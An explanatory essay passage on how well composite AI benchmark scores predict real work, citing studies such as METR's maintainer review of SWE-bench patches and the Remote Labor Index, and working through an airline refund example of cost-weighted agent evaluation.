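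The choice of tasks also affects what the scores mean. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models can do, the models will fail most of those that remain. The scores therefore don't show what share of Epoch AI's work a model could take over.

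If the November gap is real, two models can tie on the index and still perform very differently at a particular employer. The gap doesn't show how well the index predicts performance at work in general. The index was of some use even in October, when open-weight models, which tend to score lower on such indexes, struggled with tasks that the leading closed models handled well.

Another employer might see the opposite order. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, built a benchmark called GDPx with the help of 14 specialist data suppliers. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including law, finance and chip design. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, ahead of Fable 5.2, although it calls Astra bad at software engineering. Two models that tie on a general index may therefore perform about equally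 well on average across many kinds of work, but differ in how well they do a particular company's work.

Six models are far too few to solve the problem by choosing whichever weights best predict the work scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has nine evaluations, and nine adjustable weights can almost always be set to reproduce six work scores exactly, even if the scores are random numbers. A serious attempt would need results from dozens of agents, with some held back to check the predictions.

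### Would a practitioner accept the work?

Better weights can't fix a composite score if its component tests pass work that users would reject. The most careful evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model writes a code change for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. In the real projects, a maintainer reads each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), and decides whether to merge it into the main code.

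METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Those three projects covered 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged. They didn't know who or what had written each change, and they could accept it or ask for revisions.

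The models' changes passed the automated tests in 265 of 475 attempts (56%). The share that maintainers would have merged was about 35 percentage points lower. But the maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, so some of their rejections must reflect differences of taste. METR adjusted for this by dividing the models' merge rates by the human rate of 68%, which reduced the gap to 24 points. After this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

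Some reviewers may have recognised the human changes, since their projects had already adopted them. If that raised the human rate, the correction for the models is slightly too small and the true gap is smaller.

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they didn't fix the problem, broke other code, or worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Models with similar benchmark scores can still differ in these respects. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems, Claude Opus 4 on 60 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

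Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests attached to a pull request check one change, so they may reject a different solution that works. To look for such cases, METR had maintainers review 31 changes that had failed the tests, and it found a wrongly rejected solution on one problem out of 27. With so few cases, the true rate could be as high as one in five, but METR's results barely changed when it corrected for the rate it had observed.

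METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt in one harness, while a human developer normally revises a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The models are also more than a year old, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing. The study is best read as a warning against assuming that a model that scores 60% will resolve 60% of a project's problems. In an earlier METR study, open-source developers in early 2025 worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

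The Remote Labor Index tests agents on paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge each result by the customer's standard, comparing it with the work a professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5, compared with 2.5% for the best agent at the benchmark's launch. The newer models also had a stronger harness, so improvements in the models don't explain the whole rise.

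A composite score that includes realistic tasks can still hide how little of the work is acceptable. AA-Briefcase, part of the Intelligence Index, spreads its office projects over thousands of emails, messages and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 met the largest share of the grading criteria when the benchmark appeared, but met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. The index now uses an Elo rating for this component, which scores models relative to each other, so a model could lead by a wide margin without producing any work that a client would accept.

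### Taking the weights from use

The airline only needs an index that suits its own refunds, so it can use the expected success rate, which weights success with and without faults by how often each case occurs. If a share f of refunds run into a fault, A's lead over B in percentage points is 5(1 − f) − 20f, or 5 − 25f. The agents tie when f is 20%, and at 25% B leads, 63.75% to 62.5%. Single-skill tests get no weight in this sum and are used only to find out why a refund failed.

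Weights of this kind give the airline a prediction it can check. If f is 10%, A should complete 67% of its refunds and B 64.5%. The airline could send some real refunds to each agent and count how many it completes. If A completes only 55%, the test refunds were probably easier than the real ones, or the estimate of f was wrong. Checking whether A is better than B takes longer, because each agent would have to handle about 2,900 refunds before a lead of 2.5 points was twice its standard error.

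The success rate treats all failures as equally bad, so the next step is to give each kind a cost. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $10, because an employee has to finish the refund. After a fault, a quarter of the failures are double payments. These cost $250 each, made up of the $10 and a second $240 that the airline never gets back. The average failure after a fault then costs

0.75 × $10 + 0.25 × $250 = $70

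For 1,000 refunds, 100 of which run into a fault, the results are:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds completed | 670 | 645 |
| Failures without a fault, at $10 each | 270 | 315 |
| Failures after a fault, at $70 each on average | 60 | 40 |
| **Total cost of failures** | **$6,900** | **$5,950** |

A completes 25 more refunds, but B saves the airline $950. In general, B's failures cost less in total if the average failure after a fault costs more than (1 − f) ÷ 4f times as much as an ordinary one. This threshold is 2.25 times when f is 10% and 4.75 times when f is 5%. A manager who doesn't know the exact costs may still be confident about whether their ratio is above or below the threshold.

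This calculation assumes that both agents fail in the same way. If A never paid twice and always passed the case to an employee after a fault, its 60 failures would cost $10 each and its total would drop to $3,300, well below B's. The tester therefore has to count each kind of failure separately for each agent. The total should also include each agent's running costs.

### Where the method breaks down

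The frequency of faults may be hard to estimate. If the airline checks 100 past refunds and finds that 20 ran into a fault, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%. A has the higher success rate at one end of that range and B at the other. Payment logs also record timeouts more reliably than they record customers who forgot to say which booking they meant. A new service has no logs, so its owners can only work out the fault frequency at which their choice between A and B would change.

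The publisher of a general index must also decide whose use to count. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that weighting each kind of work by how common it is in the economy is a mistake when tracking the most advanced models. They expect most of the early revenue to come from fields where expensive models pay for themselves, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. That choice makes sense for an investor, but it means the index doesn't help an insurer.

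Rare disasters are harder still. Suppose an agent might leak the airline's payment records, at a cost of $1 million. One leak per 10,000 refunds would add $100 to the expected cost of each refund and outweigh everything in the table, while one per million would add $1. A test can't easily distinguish these rates. An agent with no leaks in 300 trials could still leak in up to 1% of refunds, and ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials. The airline would do better to leave such risks out of the sum. It can reject any agent that leaks data in a test, as a blocking rule does, and deny the agent access to records it doesn't need.

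The cases the agent handles also change, sometimes because of the agent itself. A new payment supplier may have fewer timeouts. Fraudsters who learn that the agent pays twice after a lost reply may try to cause lost replies. Employees may start sending the agent only simple refunds, which would raise its success rate without improving the agent. The airline should therefore recalculate the weights from recent logs, and rerun the scenarios when the model, the harness or the refund policy changes.
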